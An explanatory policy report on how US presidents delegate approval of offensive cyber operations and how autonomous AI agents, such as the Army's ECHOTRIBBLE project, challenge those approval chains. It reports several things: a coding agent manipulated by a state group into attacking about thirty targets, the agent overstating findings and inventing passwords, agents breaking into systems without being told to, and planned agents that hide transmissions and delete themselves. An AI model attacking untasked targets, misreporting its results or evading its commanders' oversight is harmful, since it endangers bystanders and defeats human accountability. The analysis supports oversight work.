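# Presidential Delegation of Authority for AI-Enabled and Machine-Speed Offensive Cyber Operations

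## How the United States approves offensive cyber operations, and what AI agents change

An offensive cyber operation is meant to disrupt, degrade, manipulate or destroy someone else's computers, networks or data. The US military conducts most American ones, and since 2018 the President has let the Secretary of Defense approve some of them without sending each to the White House. The people who wrote those rules had human planners and operators in mind. In October 2026 the Army picked a company's bid to build software that would find targets and attack them largely on its own, which raises the question of how far those rules apply to such software.

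### The stages of an operation

Spying and attacking start the same way. An operator gains access to a network, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw, and then looks for the target, which usually means moving from machine to machine and working out what each one does. These steps can happen without breaking anything, and an intelligence service might stop here and read email for years. In an offensive operation, the operator goes on to cause a cyber effect, such as wiping a server or shutting down equipment that a computer controls. The last step is to assess whether the target went down and whether anything else went down with it.

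The line between spying and attack is blurry. A presidential memorandum of August 2026, which lets vetted private companies act against foreign cybercriminals under government supervision, publicly defines both. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a cyber effects operation results in "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction" of networks or the information on them. Yet a surveillance operation may also involve manipulation or temporary disruption, as long as nobody intends to cause physical effects or make the infrastructure less usable. The same brief outage could therefore count as either, depending on the intent behind it. This test is harder to apply when software, rather than a person, chose the step.

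### Who takes part

The President sets the policy, usually through directives that the White House need not publish and often classifies. The Secretary of Defense, also called the Secretary of War since September 2025, holds whatever approval authority the President delegates. The Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy, a post Congress created in its defense act for fiscal year 2023, supervises policy under the Secretary, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*.

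US Cyber Command plans and conducts most military cyber operations. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* in January 2026, Rudd, as the nominee to lead the command, described the job as directing, synchronizing and coordinating those operations. The same officer also directs the National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence service. Cyber Command may need access that the agency gained for spying, and using it in an attack may expose it and cause the agency to lose it.

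The armed services supply the forces, in the Army's case through Army Cyber Command. Other intelligence agencies provide information about targets. The CIA can carry out covert action under separate rules, which require a written presidential finding. Congress writes the statutes and funds the forces, and the Pentagon must notify it of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours.

### From White House review to delegation

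President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The public can read it only because Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked it to The Guardian, which published it in June 2013. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, a page from the privacy group EPIC, highlights the directive's order to list potential targets where an attack would offer "a favorable balance of effectiveness and risk". The provision that mattered more for approvals required the President's specific consent, outside emergencies, for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States. Other departments could object through the committees of the National Security Council, and critics complained that the process was slow.

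In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), titled *United States Cyber Operations Policy*. The Pentagon's general counsel said in March 2020 that it allows the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. According to the Wiley lawyers, it delegates the Secretary's own authorities so that Cyber Command can act with more agility. The two descriptions differ somewhat on who ends up holding the power, and nobody outside government can check them against the memorandum because its text remains secret.

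The Biden administration then opened a review. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* attributes the review to the National Security Council, which objected that no other weapon system could be used outside combat without White House approval. Press reports in 2022 described a revision that let the Pentagon keep most of its latitude. The White House published neither the revision nor a summary of it.

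NSPM-13 may still be in force unchanged, although officials have talked about revising it. Sutton told senators in May 2025 that she would reassess the policies for offensive operations, NSPM-13 in particular, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*. Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four people familiar with the plans, who said in December 2025 that the White House would re-examine NSPM-13 as part of carrying out a new cyber strategy. The strategy came out in March 2026. No replacement or amendment has been announced since, and the Wiley lawyers were still using NSPM-13 as their point of comparison for military operations in August. This is fairly weak evidence that the policy is unchanged, because a classified amendment could leave no public trace.

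The NSPM-13 that covers cyber operations is the 2018 memorandum. Trump's second-term memoranda started again from one, so a 2026 reference to "NSPM-13" could in principle mean an unrelated document. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* dates the new NSPM-7, on domestic terrorism, to September 2025.

### What the approving official reads

Before an operation, whoever holds the approval authority decides whether to approve its concept of operations, a document that states the operation's purpose, targets, methods, expected effects and risks. Planners write it and lawyers review it. Other agencies can object if the plan would interfere with their own operations, a step known as deconfliction. For example, an intelligence service may be collecting intelligence from a server that Cyber Command wants to wipe.

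The required contents of such a document under NSPM-13 are secret, but the August 2026 memorandum gives some idea of what they might be. Under the memorandum, executive directors selected by the Justice and Homeland Security departments must review and approve every "cyber operations package". The workflow includes deconfliction with the Pentagon, the State and Treasury departments and the intelligence agencies. A company must also give warning if it comes to believe that an approved operation may cause loss of life or an event on the level of an armed attack. This process depends on someone being able to describe the operation beforehand, and on someone watching closely enough to notice if it departs from that description.

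### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input at each step. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* uses a definition from IBM, in which an agent can accomplish a specific goal "with limited supervision" and adapts as it goes.

Many AI tools only help an operator, for instance by drafting code or sorting stolen files. They pose little difficulty for approval because a person still chooses what happens next. *When AI runs the operations*, a Just Security article by Kraprayoon and Ee, distinguishes these tools from systems that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. Something close to such an operation has already happened. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had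 manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking roughly thirty targets around the world. The group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Claude made reasoning errors, but the attackers still got into several networks. In March 2026 the White House strategy included a pledge to adopt agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption", where "disruption" refers to offensive activity.

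AI agents unsettle the assumption that the person who approves an operation knows its target, method and likely effect. In a conventional operation, the official may know these imperfectly, and operators do improvise. But someone on the team knows the next step before taking it, and can stop and ask if it looks different from the plan.

A reviewer can learn much less from an AI agent's code than from the code of Stuxnet, a self-spreading worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, long before AI agents. Stuxnet got into a plant with no internet connection and also spread far outside it, but its builders had written its behavior into the code, and it did damage only where it found one particular arrangement of industrial controllers. A reviewer with enough time could have read the code and worked out what it would do on a given machine. An agent has a model and a goal, and it chooses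 many of its steps only after it encounters the network.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project is the best public example of what a commander might one day ask permission to use. Some of the information about it comes from the Army's partners and some from a leak, and it helps to distinguish the two.

The public part comes from the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC) in Georgia, which has worked with Army Cyber Command since December 2020. Its mission includes "delivering cyberspace effects" (Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center, *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*). *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reviews what CFIC posted about the project. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work both in cloud systems and on "air-gapped" ones, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks. On June 24, 43 people from 29 organizations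 attended an event in Augusta, where the slides included an example of how the software would work. Someone loads it onto a laptop, and it searches the local network for more machines to infect. It then builds a separate version of itself to suit each one it finds, in this case a tablet and two desktop computers running different operating systems. Companies later submitted 65 white papers. Five companies presented in early October, and on October 8 the assessors chose one, which CFIC does not name.

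The offensive purpose is clearest in leaked documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to potential contractors, which Biddle (2026) reported on for The Intercept in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. In a question-and-answer document, the command described the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralizing a target could mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or "deleting the threat from the target". *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Biddle's story, includes details that bear directly on approval. The Army would give the agents some "predefined triggers" that dictate what to attack and where, but the software must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". The agents would report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they could not avoid, and delete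 themselves when finished.

Such an agent would leave parts of a concept of operations unsettled. The triggers might specify the target, depending on how tightly the Army writes them, but the method is mostly open because the agent picks its own route and builds its own copies for whatever devices it finds. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, told Biddle that the agents may well hit their target but asked what path they would take to it. An adversary may have set up its command system inside an American water utility, and an agent that went through the utility could take the utility down as well. An official who had approved an attack on the adversary would not have approved an attack on the utility, or even have heard of it. The operation would also be harder to assess, because an agent that reports little and then erases itself leaves its commander without much evidence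 of what it did on the way.

William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, told Biddle that publicly available AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize an action as a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, called the project "incredibly dangerous". He is not a neutral judge, because he founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. Biddle could also point to incidents in which agents had broken into Australian government computers and the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without being told to attack anything. Those agents were not purpose-built military systems, and it is an open question whether triggers and testing would make a weapon less likely to do the same.

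Army Cyber Command did not respond to Biddle's questions before the story ran, including one about how it would prevent inadvertent damage. The closest to an official answer is what commanders have said about AI in general. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes a Cyber Command official named Novotny as saying in April 2026, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in August that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. He was talking about agents that search the Pentagon's own network for intruders. Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that by October he was describing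 human oversight of AI as something the command constantly refines.

These assurances can be consistent with the demand for "minimal human oversight". If a commander who approves the launch counts as the human in the loop, an agent could act alone for days afterwards and Novotny's promise would still hold.

Much else is unknown, including the company, the price and the AI model. The June slides put delivery of a prototype around November 23, about six months after the start of work. But there was still no contract when the assessors made their choice in October, so either the schedule has slipped or the company had a large head start. No public document connects ECHOTRIBBLE to NSPM-13, but it is reasonable to infer a connection because Army Cyber Command supplies forces to Cyber Command, and the 2018 delegation was for Cyber Command's offensive operations.

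Suppose the Secretary of Defense receives a concept of operations for ECHOTRIBBLE. The planners can easily state the purpose and perhaps the target, but under methods they can write little more than that the agent will find a way. The Secretary might approve boundaries instead of a plan and trust the software to stay inside them. Or the Secretary might conclude that the President did not mean to delegate decisions on plans this incomplete, and send it back to the White House. The right choice depends on whether approvals written for operations that people plan and carry out can govern a system like this at all.

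## Deciding whether an operation needs machine-speed approval

The usual argument for approving an AI agent's actions in advance is that a person would take too long to approve them one by one. This is sometimes true, but an operation with steps that last a fraction of a second can still leave plenty of time for a decision, so the claim is worth checking stage by stage.

Two lengths of time matter at each stage. The decision time starts when an official has the relevant facts and ends when the answer reaches the operator. The window starts at the same time and ends when action would no longer serve its purpose. If the window is longer than the decision time, someone can decide case by case. If it is shorter, planners should ask whether they could have sought the decision earlier, using what they already knew. For a target they have studied for months, they usually could. The difficult cases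 combine a short window with a deciding fact that arrives late, such as the start of an enemy attack. These call for pre-authorization, in which an official approves an action in advance, to be taken only if certain conditions are met.

### A planned operation

Suppose Cyber Command wants to shut down the computers that schedule a foreign navy's fuel deliveries on the night US forces begin an operation nearby. Real timings are secret, so the numbers below are invented. The last column is for a hypothetical team whose AI agents do most of the technical work.

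| Stage | People do the work | AI agents do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain access to the network | 120 days | 10 days |
| Find the right computers and prepare the tool | 45 days | 5 days |
| Review and approve the concept of operations | 10 days | 10 days |
| Cause the effect | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Assess the damage | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 177 days | 27 days |

A delay in gaining access can matter because the navy might fix the flaw the operators meant to use. But approval of the effect need not cause that delay. Spying also starts with gaining access, so operators can often begin before anyone has decided whether to break something. Finding the right computers also takes time, and reviewers need the results because a concept of operations has to name a target.

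The approval takes 10 of the 177 days, or under 6 percent, and causes no delay if it finishes before the chosen night. Nobody has to make a decision during the 20 seconds the effect lasts. The operation does need a late check that the facts still hold. For instance, the navy might have moved its scheduling software onto a machine that also serves a hospital, and a person can look into that an hour beforehand.

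With AI agents, the same 10 days make up 37 percent of the total. This is a good reason to speed up the review, and it will become a stronger one as the technical work gets faster, but it does little to justify letting software decide in seconds. The Pentagon has said the 2018 delegation is for time-sensitive operations, but an operation with a two-day window is time-sensitive and still gives the Secretary of Defense time to read the plan.

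In this example the wider military operation sets the date, which is probably common. The commander of U.S. Cyber Command has described integrating cyber operations with those of other forces in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. A cyber effect that must coincide with the arrival of ships or aircraft has to wait for them, however fast the software is.

### How fast AI agents work

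Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed public timings of a real campaign, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group misused Claude Code. At its peak, the campaign ran at several operations per second, too fast for a person to approve each one. The attackers instead kept a few decisions for themselves, including when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to reach more machines, and which data to take.

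These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next move. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest times match Claude's shortest and the longest match the longest, the operator spent between 3 and 6 percent as long as Claude did.

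An American approval would take longer, because the attackers presumably had no lawyers to consult or other agencies to wait for. The figures may also count only the minutes that operators spent at the keyboard, not any hours when a request sat unread. But they show that an agent can work at machine speed between slower human decisions.

The attackers also had a practical reason to check Claude's work. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A false password wastes some of a spy's time, but a false identification could lead a commander to destroy the wrong server.

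More recent attackers may have supervised their agents less. In July 2026, agents attacking Taiwan's government mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) attributes these figures to Dream, an Israeli AI firm that discovered the attack. Some experts believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, which suggests that people did more than launch the attack. The ministry also said the affected bodies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

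In the newest case, The New York Times reported on December 4, 2026, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The tool lets users attack many organizations in rapid succession, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), but no timings are public. As far as anyone has disclosed, all of these cases were spying campaigns, so they are little evidence of how long an AI agent would need to find and destroy a particular target.

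Laboratory tests give more exact measurements under easier conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results for its hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, breached it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

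That is extremely cheap and probably much faster than a human team, but it still leaves time for an official to review the plan halfway through. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An agent that had to hide from defenders might well be slower.

The institute also tracks how long a task a model can complete alone, and it is easy to mistake this for a measure of speed. Its researchers estimate how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore do work that takes an expert an hour, but it might finish in five minutes or in three hours. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, having put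 the doubling time at 8 months the previous November. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

These estimates are rough because the researchers timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. But results on the cyber ranges show the same rapid progress. In the spring of 2026, a version of Mythos Preview that started with access to a small, undefended network solved it in 6 of 10 attempts. By December, models were solving a much harder network every time.

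Progress has been fast enough to make some recent assessments outdated. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argued that agents struggled to sustain an attack through many stages and often needed several tries. The December results address much of that. The paper also argued that no benchmark measures the judgments a military operation requires, such as whether an attack is worth the risk of exposing a secret tool or revealing who carried it out, and the December results don't change that. They also don't show how agents perform against human defenders who respond to the attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, calls for tests with active defenders because the agents have outgrown simpler settings.

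### An attack in progress

Delay is far more dangerous once an attack is under way. Suppose an intruder's AI agent is moving through a US military logistics network, and will start wiping databases ten minutes after the first alert. The numbers are again invented.

| Possible response | Time after the alert | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Software disconnects the infected machines | 5 seconds | Yes |
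| An analyst reads the alert and disconnects them | 15 minutes | No |
| Investigators trace the foreign server controlling the agent | 6 hours | No |
| Cyber Command gains access to that server and disrupts it | 3 days | No |

Ten minutes is a harsh assumption, because the attackers in the cases above took hours or days. But the response time starts at the first alert, and a defender who notices the intruder late may be able to act only in the last few minutes of a long campaign.

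The case for pre-authorizing automatic responses is strong on the military's own network. Only an automatic response arrives in time, and its mistakes are usually bearable. If the software disconnects a healthy machine, some people lose service until an administrator reconnects it. Commanders should still exempt any machine whose sudden loss could get someone killed.

By contrast, if approval to disrupt the foreign server took a day, Cyber Command could seek it while its operators were still trying to get into the server, so abolishing the approval step wouldn't save any time. The server might also be a hijacked machine at a university in a friendly country, in which case the review would be worthwhile.

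The exception is a server that Cyber Command has already penetrated. Operators might be able to disrupt it within seconds, so only the day of approval would delay them. This is the best case for pre-authorizing an effect on a foreign network, and one of the easier ones to write down, because planners can describe the server beforehand. They would still need to explain why disrupting it would stop the attack, since an agent already inside the logistics network might carry on without its server. There may also be a gentler way to stop the attack. The group that misused Claude Code depended on accounts with Anthropic, which banned them as it found them. Account bans wouldn't work against a group running a model on its own hardware.

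Military officials have discussed machine-speed action mostly in connection with defense. On April 27, 2026, the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, to a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon, set in 2027. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, designed the scenario, in which an adversary in an Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond (U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026)). According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the organizers ran it as a seminar, not a move-by-move simulation of the fighting. Each executive suggested ways to handle the conflict and then took questions from officers and officials, and the exercise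 produced no definitive answers.

This makes it weak evidence that approval is too slow. The organizers wrote the adversary's speed into the scenario, so the discussion could explore how to cope with such an adversary but couldn't test whether one exists. Some of the companies also sell the kind of tools the scenario called for. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reported that, according to officials, the Army wanted to learn how AI could secure its networks, not how to use it offensively.

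The exercise led officials to ask how much autonomy to allow. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, suggested that less human involvement might be appropriate during a conflict than in peacetime. Army Cyber Command's Lieutenant General Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents. He also distinguished human speed, machine speed and organizational speed. This distinction is useful because a ten-day approval probably involves a few hours of reading and a long wait between offices, and the Army can shorten the wait without cutting the time spent reading.

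The tools may be weakest in defense, where seconds count most. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that defensive agents face more fundamental technical barriers than offensive ones. Researchers train most defensive agents in simulations that show the whole network, but real defenders see only part of it, often late. An agent trained on one network may also need retraining before it can work on another of a different size. These problems apply mainly to agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator, and agents built on language models might avoid some of them. Still, a commander who pre-authorizes automatic disconnection based on a simulation could find that the agent performs worse on a real network.

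### Whether adversaries' speed forces advance approval

The argument that fast adversaries leave no time for approval depends partly on how many incidents happen at once. An official who needs ten minutes to review a response can easily deal with one incident, but 200 at once would take more than 33 hours. Claude was already working against several targets in parallel in 2025, and tools like Artex seem likely to make large simultaneous campaigns more common. Opportunities to strike back may also get shorter. If foreign defenders use AI to find and fix their flaws, access that once lasted months might last days.

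The agents could also improve a lot. Kraprayoon and Ee draw on a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These would run whole campaigns without supervision and at least match ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. No such system is known to exist. The institute forecasts that they could become feasible between 2028 and 2030, but describes this as a naive extension of past trends. It assumed that cyber ability doubles every eight months. Using 4.7 months instead would bring those dates forward by nine months to two years.

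Such agents might let a military launch an operation on demand instead of after months of preparation. That would remove much of the slack in the planned operation above, and approval could become the slowest part. The institute still recommends that high-risk offensive operations require executive-level authorization and a documented risk assessment. It expects the agents to be fast, but it also expects that operators could lose control of them, a risk that grows if nobody reviews the plan.

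For now, most offensive work is slow for reasons other than approval. Operators have to gain access, intelligence analysts have to learn what a machine does and who else depends on it, and commanders have to fit the effect into a wider plan. AI is likely to speed up gaining access more than the other steps. An agent can map a network in an afternoon, but the map may not show that a clinic two towns away relies on one of its servers. The Chinese group that attacked through Claude Code had strong reasons to hurry, yet its operators still stopped to approve the important steps. Adversaries' speed therefore justifies advance approval for automatic defense at home, and perhaps for a small number of foreign targets where access is already in place, but not for offensive operations in general.

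Cyber Command makes a version of the speed argument in its budget documents, where it says it needs AI to find and counter adversaries "at machine speed". It requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" program in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). But it plans to spend the offensive share of the money on slow stages that come before the effect, including by developing targets faster, automating some of the planning and adding automation to work that people now do by hand.

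The request is evidence of what the command intends, but only weak evidence of what it can do. Congress decides how much the command gets, and the command expects its requests to fall to $124 million in fiscal 2028 and $47 million by fiscal 2030. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, quotes an unnamed command official who said in September, "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". A command with scattered pilot projects may be some way from fielding an agent that needs approval in seconds.

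Planners may also want advance approval for an agent that cannot ask for permission. On an air-gapped network, ECHOTRIBBLE might have hours before its next step and still be unable to contact anyone, so a faster approval process wouldn't help. The planners should give this lack of contact, rather than speed, as the reason for their request, because the official must then decide whether the target is worth attacking with an agent that nobody can call back.

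## Tracing the legal authority from the President to the operator

An official who approves an attack needs the legal authority to do so, and in the United States that authority passes down from the President through a chain of people. In an ordinary cyber operation, the chain ends with an operator at a keyboard. It is less clear where the chain ends when an AI agent picks its own route, or even its own target.

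### The President's constitutional power

Article II of the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, while Congress has the power to declare war. To decide whether the President can order an operation without congressional approval, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel asks whether it amounts to "war" in the constitutional sense. If it does not, the office believes the President can order it alone. Law professor Robert Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020) traces this test through opinions on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. The test depends heavily on whether American troops face serious danger over a long period, and the office concluded that even the sustained air campaign in Libya did not amount to war.

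Almost no cyber operation counts as war under this test, because the people conducting it are usually far from the target. Chesney allows a possible exception for an attack that leaves a large population without electricity for a long time, though he is unsure.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a sixty-day limit on keeping forces in "hostilities" without approval from Congress. Administrations have also read that word narrowly. In 2011 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the Libya campaign did not qualify because its mission and military means were limited and American casualties and escalation were unlikely. He added that the answer might change if any of these factors were missing. An AI agent puts no American in danger, but if it could spread to unintended targets, escalation might no longer be unlikely. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic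 Accountability?* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, raised a related concern that increasingly autonomous cyber systems may draw countries into hostilities without advance notice.

Critics dispute how far the President can act alone. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) points to the recent strikes on boats, Iranian nuclear facilities and the Houthis in Yemen, all supported by cyber operations. Matthew Waxman, however, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, questions the habit of treating every cyberattack as a war powers issue. His objection is reasonable for small operations, such as Cyber Command's disruption of a Russian troll farm's network in 2018.

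Congress has also authorized some operations in advance. The 2001 authorization to use force against terrorist groups covers cyber operations against the same enemies, and section 1642 of the 2019 defense act authorizes responses to cyber campaigns by four named countries. Outside such statutes, the President relies on Article II, which settles little about how the military must carry out an operation, including how much of the work it can leave to software.

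### From the President to the Secretary

Under section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code, the President can delegate a function to the head of a department or to any other official whose post requires Senate confirmation. The official can then perform it without further approval. The President must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register. The President can attach conditions to the delegation or revoke it at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does.

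NSPM-13 fits section 301 awkwardly because its text is secret, but that doesn't make it unlawful. Congress preserved any "existing or inherent right" of the President to delegate in section 302. Government lawyers could also argue that section 301 covers only functions that statutes give the President, whereas command of the military comes from the Constitution. Secret delegations have a long history. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a 2024 article by Deeks, notes that President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

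A President can also bar the recipient of a power from delegating it further. In 2012 President Obama delegated three minor personnel functions to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary could redelegate two of them, but only to Senate-confirmed civilians in his own office, and he could not redelegate the third, which concerned appointments in the Marine Band. A President could restrict the authority to conduct cyberattacks in the same way, but the public cannot tell whether NSPM-13 includes such a clause.

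### From the Secretary to the operator

Section 113 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, gives the Secretary of Defense "authority, direction, and control" over the Department of Defense, subject to the President's direction. Unless a law specifically prohibits it, the Secretary can act through "such persons in, or organizations of" the department as he designates, and he stays responsible for the result. The people he designates don't need Senate confirmation. In principle, then, a Secretary could delegate a power far down the department unless the President or another statute forbids it.

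Under 10 U.S.C. § 162, the usual chain of command for operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, such as Cyber Command. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass orders along, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command of the military. Under 10 U.S.C. § 164, the commander answers to the President and the Secretary for the missions they assign.

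Cyber Command gets its mission from its founding statute, 10 U.S.C. § 167b, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*. Under subsection (e), however, the statute does not authorize activities that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Pentagon conducted them as intelligence work, so the command needs another legal basis for those.

Below the commander, orders reach the mission teams through four armed-service headquarters and two subordinate commands, according to another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*. The operator at the bottom of this chain cannot choose which country to attack, but she has some discretion in carrying out her orders and might, for example, choose which stolen password to try.

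These provisions specify who can give orders to whom, but not how detailed an order must be or how much judgment the recipient can use. This causes few problems with human operators, because training and habit fill most of the gap. An AI agent has neither, and it might make hundreds of small choices in an afternoon.

### What section 394 settles

The most relevant statute is 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. Congress passed a short version in 2015 and expanded it in August 2018, the same month Trump replaced Obama's directive. It requires the Secretary to prepare for military cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them in defense of the United States and its allies. Congress affirmed that these can include operations short of hostilities, or outside areas of fighting, for purposes such as deterrence or preparing for a conflict.

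Section 394 does not define appropriate authorization, and Congress made clear that it was not authorizing any specific operation. An operator therefore cannot rely on the statute alone to wipe a server; she needs an order that traces back to someone with the power to give it.

Later provisions build on section 394. One from 2023 lets the Secretary conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the southern border. Congress described the targets by what they do, without listing every organization or any of their computers, so the computers that belong to them still have to be identified. Congress presumably expected a person to do this, but the provision doesn't require it.

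The most consequential rule in section 394 classifies a clandestine military cyber operation as a "traditional military activity", which keeps it out of the legal category of covert action.

### Why the covert action label matters

Covert action is activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the President must first make a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President can decide before the finding is written, as long as someone records the decision at once and turns it into a written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve action already taken. No agency can spend money on covert action without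 a finding.

These rules apply when an agency uses cyber capabilities in a covert action (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Most secret cyberattacks would fit the basic definition of covert action. The exception for traditional military activities excludes the military's attacks, though officials argued for years about whether hacking could qualify as such an activity.

According to Chesney, some of them asked whether a cyber operation was similar enough to older kinds of military operation. Others used a test that Congress and the first Bush administration had worked out. Under that test, service members had to command the operation and carry out all of it, and either fighting had to be under way or the President or Secretary had to have approved planning for it. Because of the dispute, the Pentagon could propose operations outside areas of active fighting only if it was prepared to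 conduct them openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States. In their 2018 report, congressional negotiators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on the question.

Section 394 largely ended the argument. A secret military cyber operation now gets the exception automatically if the President or the Secretary authorizes it and it meets one of several conditions, such as defending against cyberattacks. One condition is that the President or the Secretary directed the operation, so Chesney doubts that the list excludes much. The main safeguard is therefore approval by the President or the Secretary, which need not be in writing.

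The Secretary's approval is a weaker check than a presidential finding. As Chesney explains, a President who has signed a finding cannot later claim ignorance, which gives the White House a strong reason to screen out bad ideas. That incentive has led to a review in which other departments, such as State, can object. The Secretary's approval does not guarantee any of this. Congress accepted the weaker check, along with separate reporting duties, in exchange for faster approvals. If an AI agent makes some of the important choices, even the Secretary's approval might not cover them.

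### How an agent could cross the line

Suppose the Secretary authorizes a secret operation to wipe a hostile group's server, and the agent reaches it through a bank's systems in a neutral country. If the order left the route open, going through the bank probably doesn't change how the operation is classified, because the Secretary's approval still covers it and its purpose is the same. The bank would still have good reason to object.

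A change of target is more serious. If the agent also wipes the bank's server, the wipe arguably loses the automatic protection of section 394 because the Secretary never authorized it. It still looks more like a military operation that exceeded its authority than like covert action, because covert action requires an activity to influence conditions abroad, and nobody was trying to influence anything through the bank. Government lawyers could also use the older test for traditional military activity, but that test requires service members to carry out the whole operation, so they would have to argue that the agent is just the service members' equipment.

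Suppose a commander learns that the agent is disrupting the bank and lets it continue because the group keeps its money there. A person now wants both to disrupt the bank and to hide the American role. If neither the President nor the Secretary has approved this, it starts to look like covert action without a finding. A finding signed afterward could cover what the agent does next, but not what it has already done to the bank. The military's role is also a problem, because a longstanding executive order generally leaves covert action to the CIA unless the President specifically chooses another agency.

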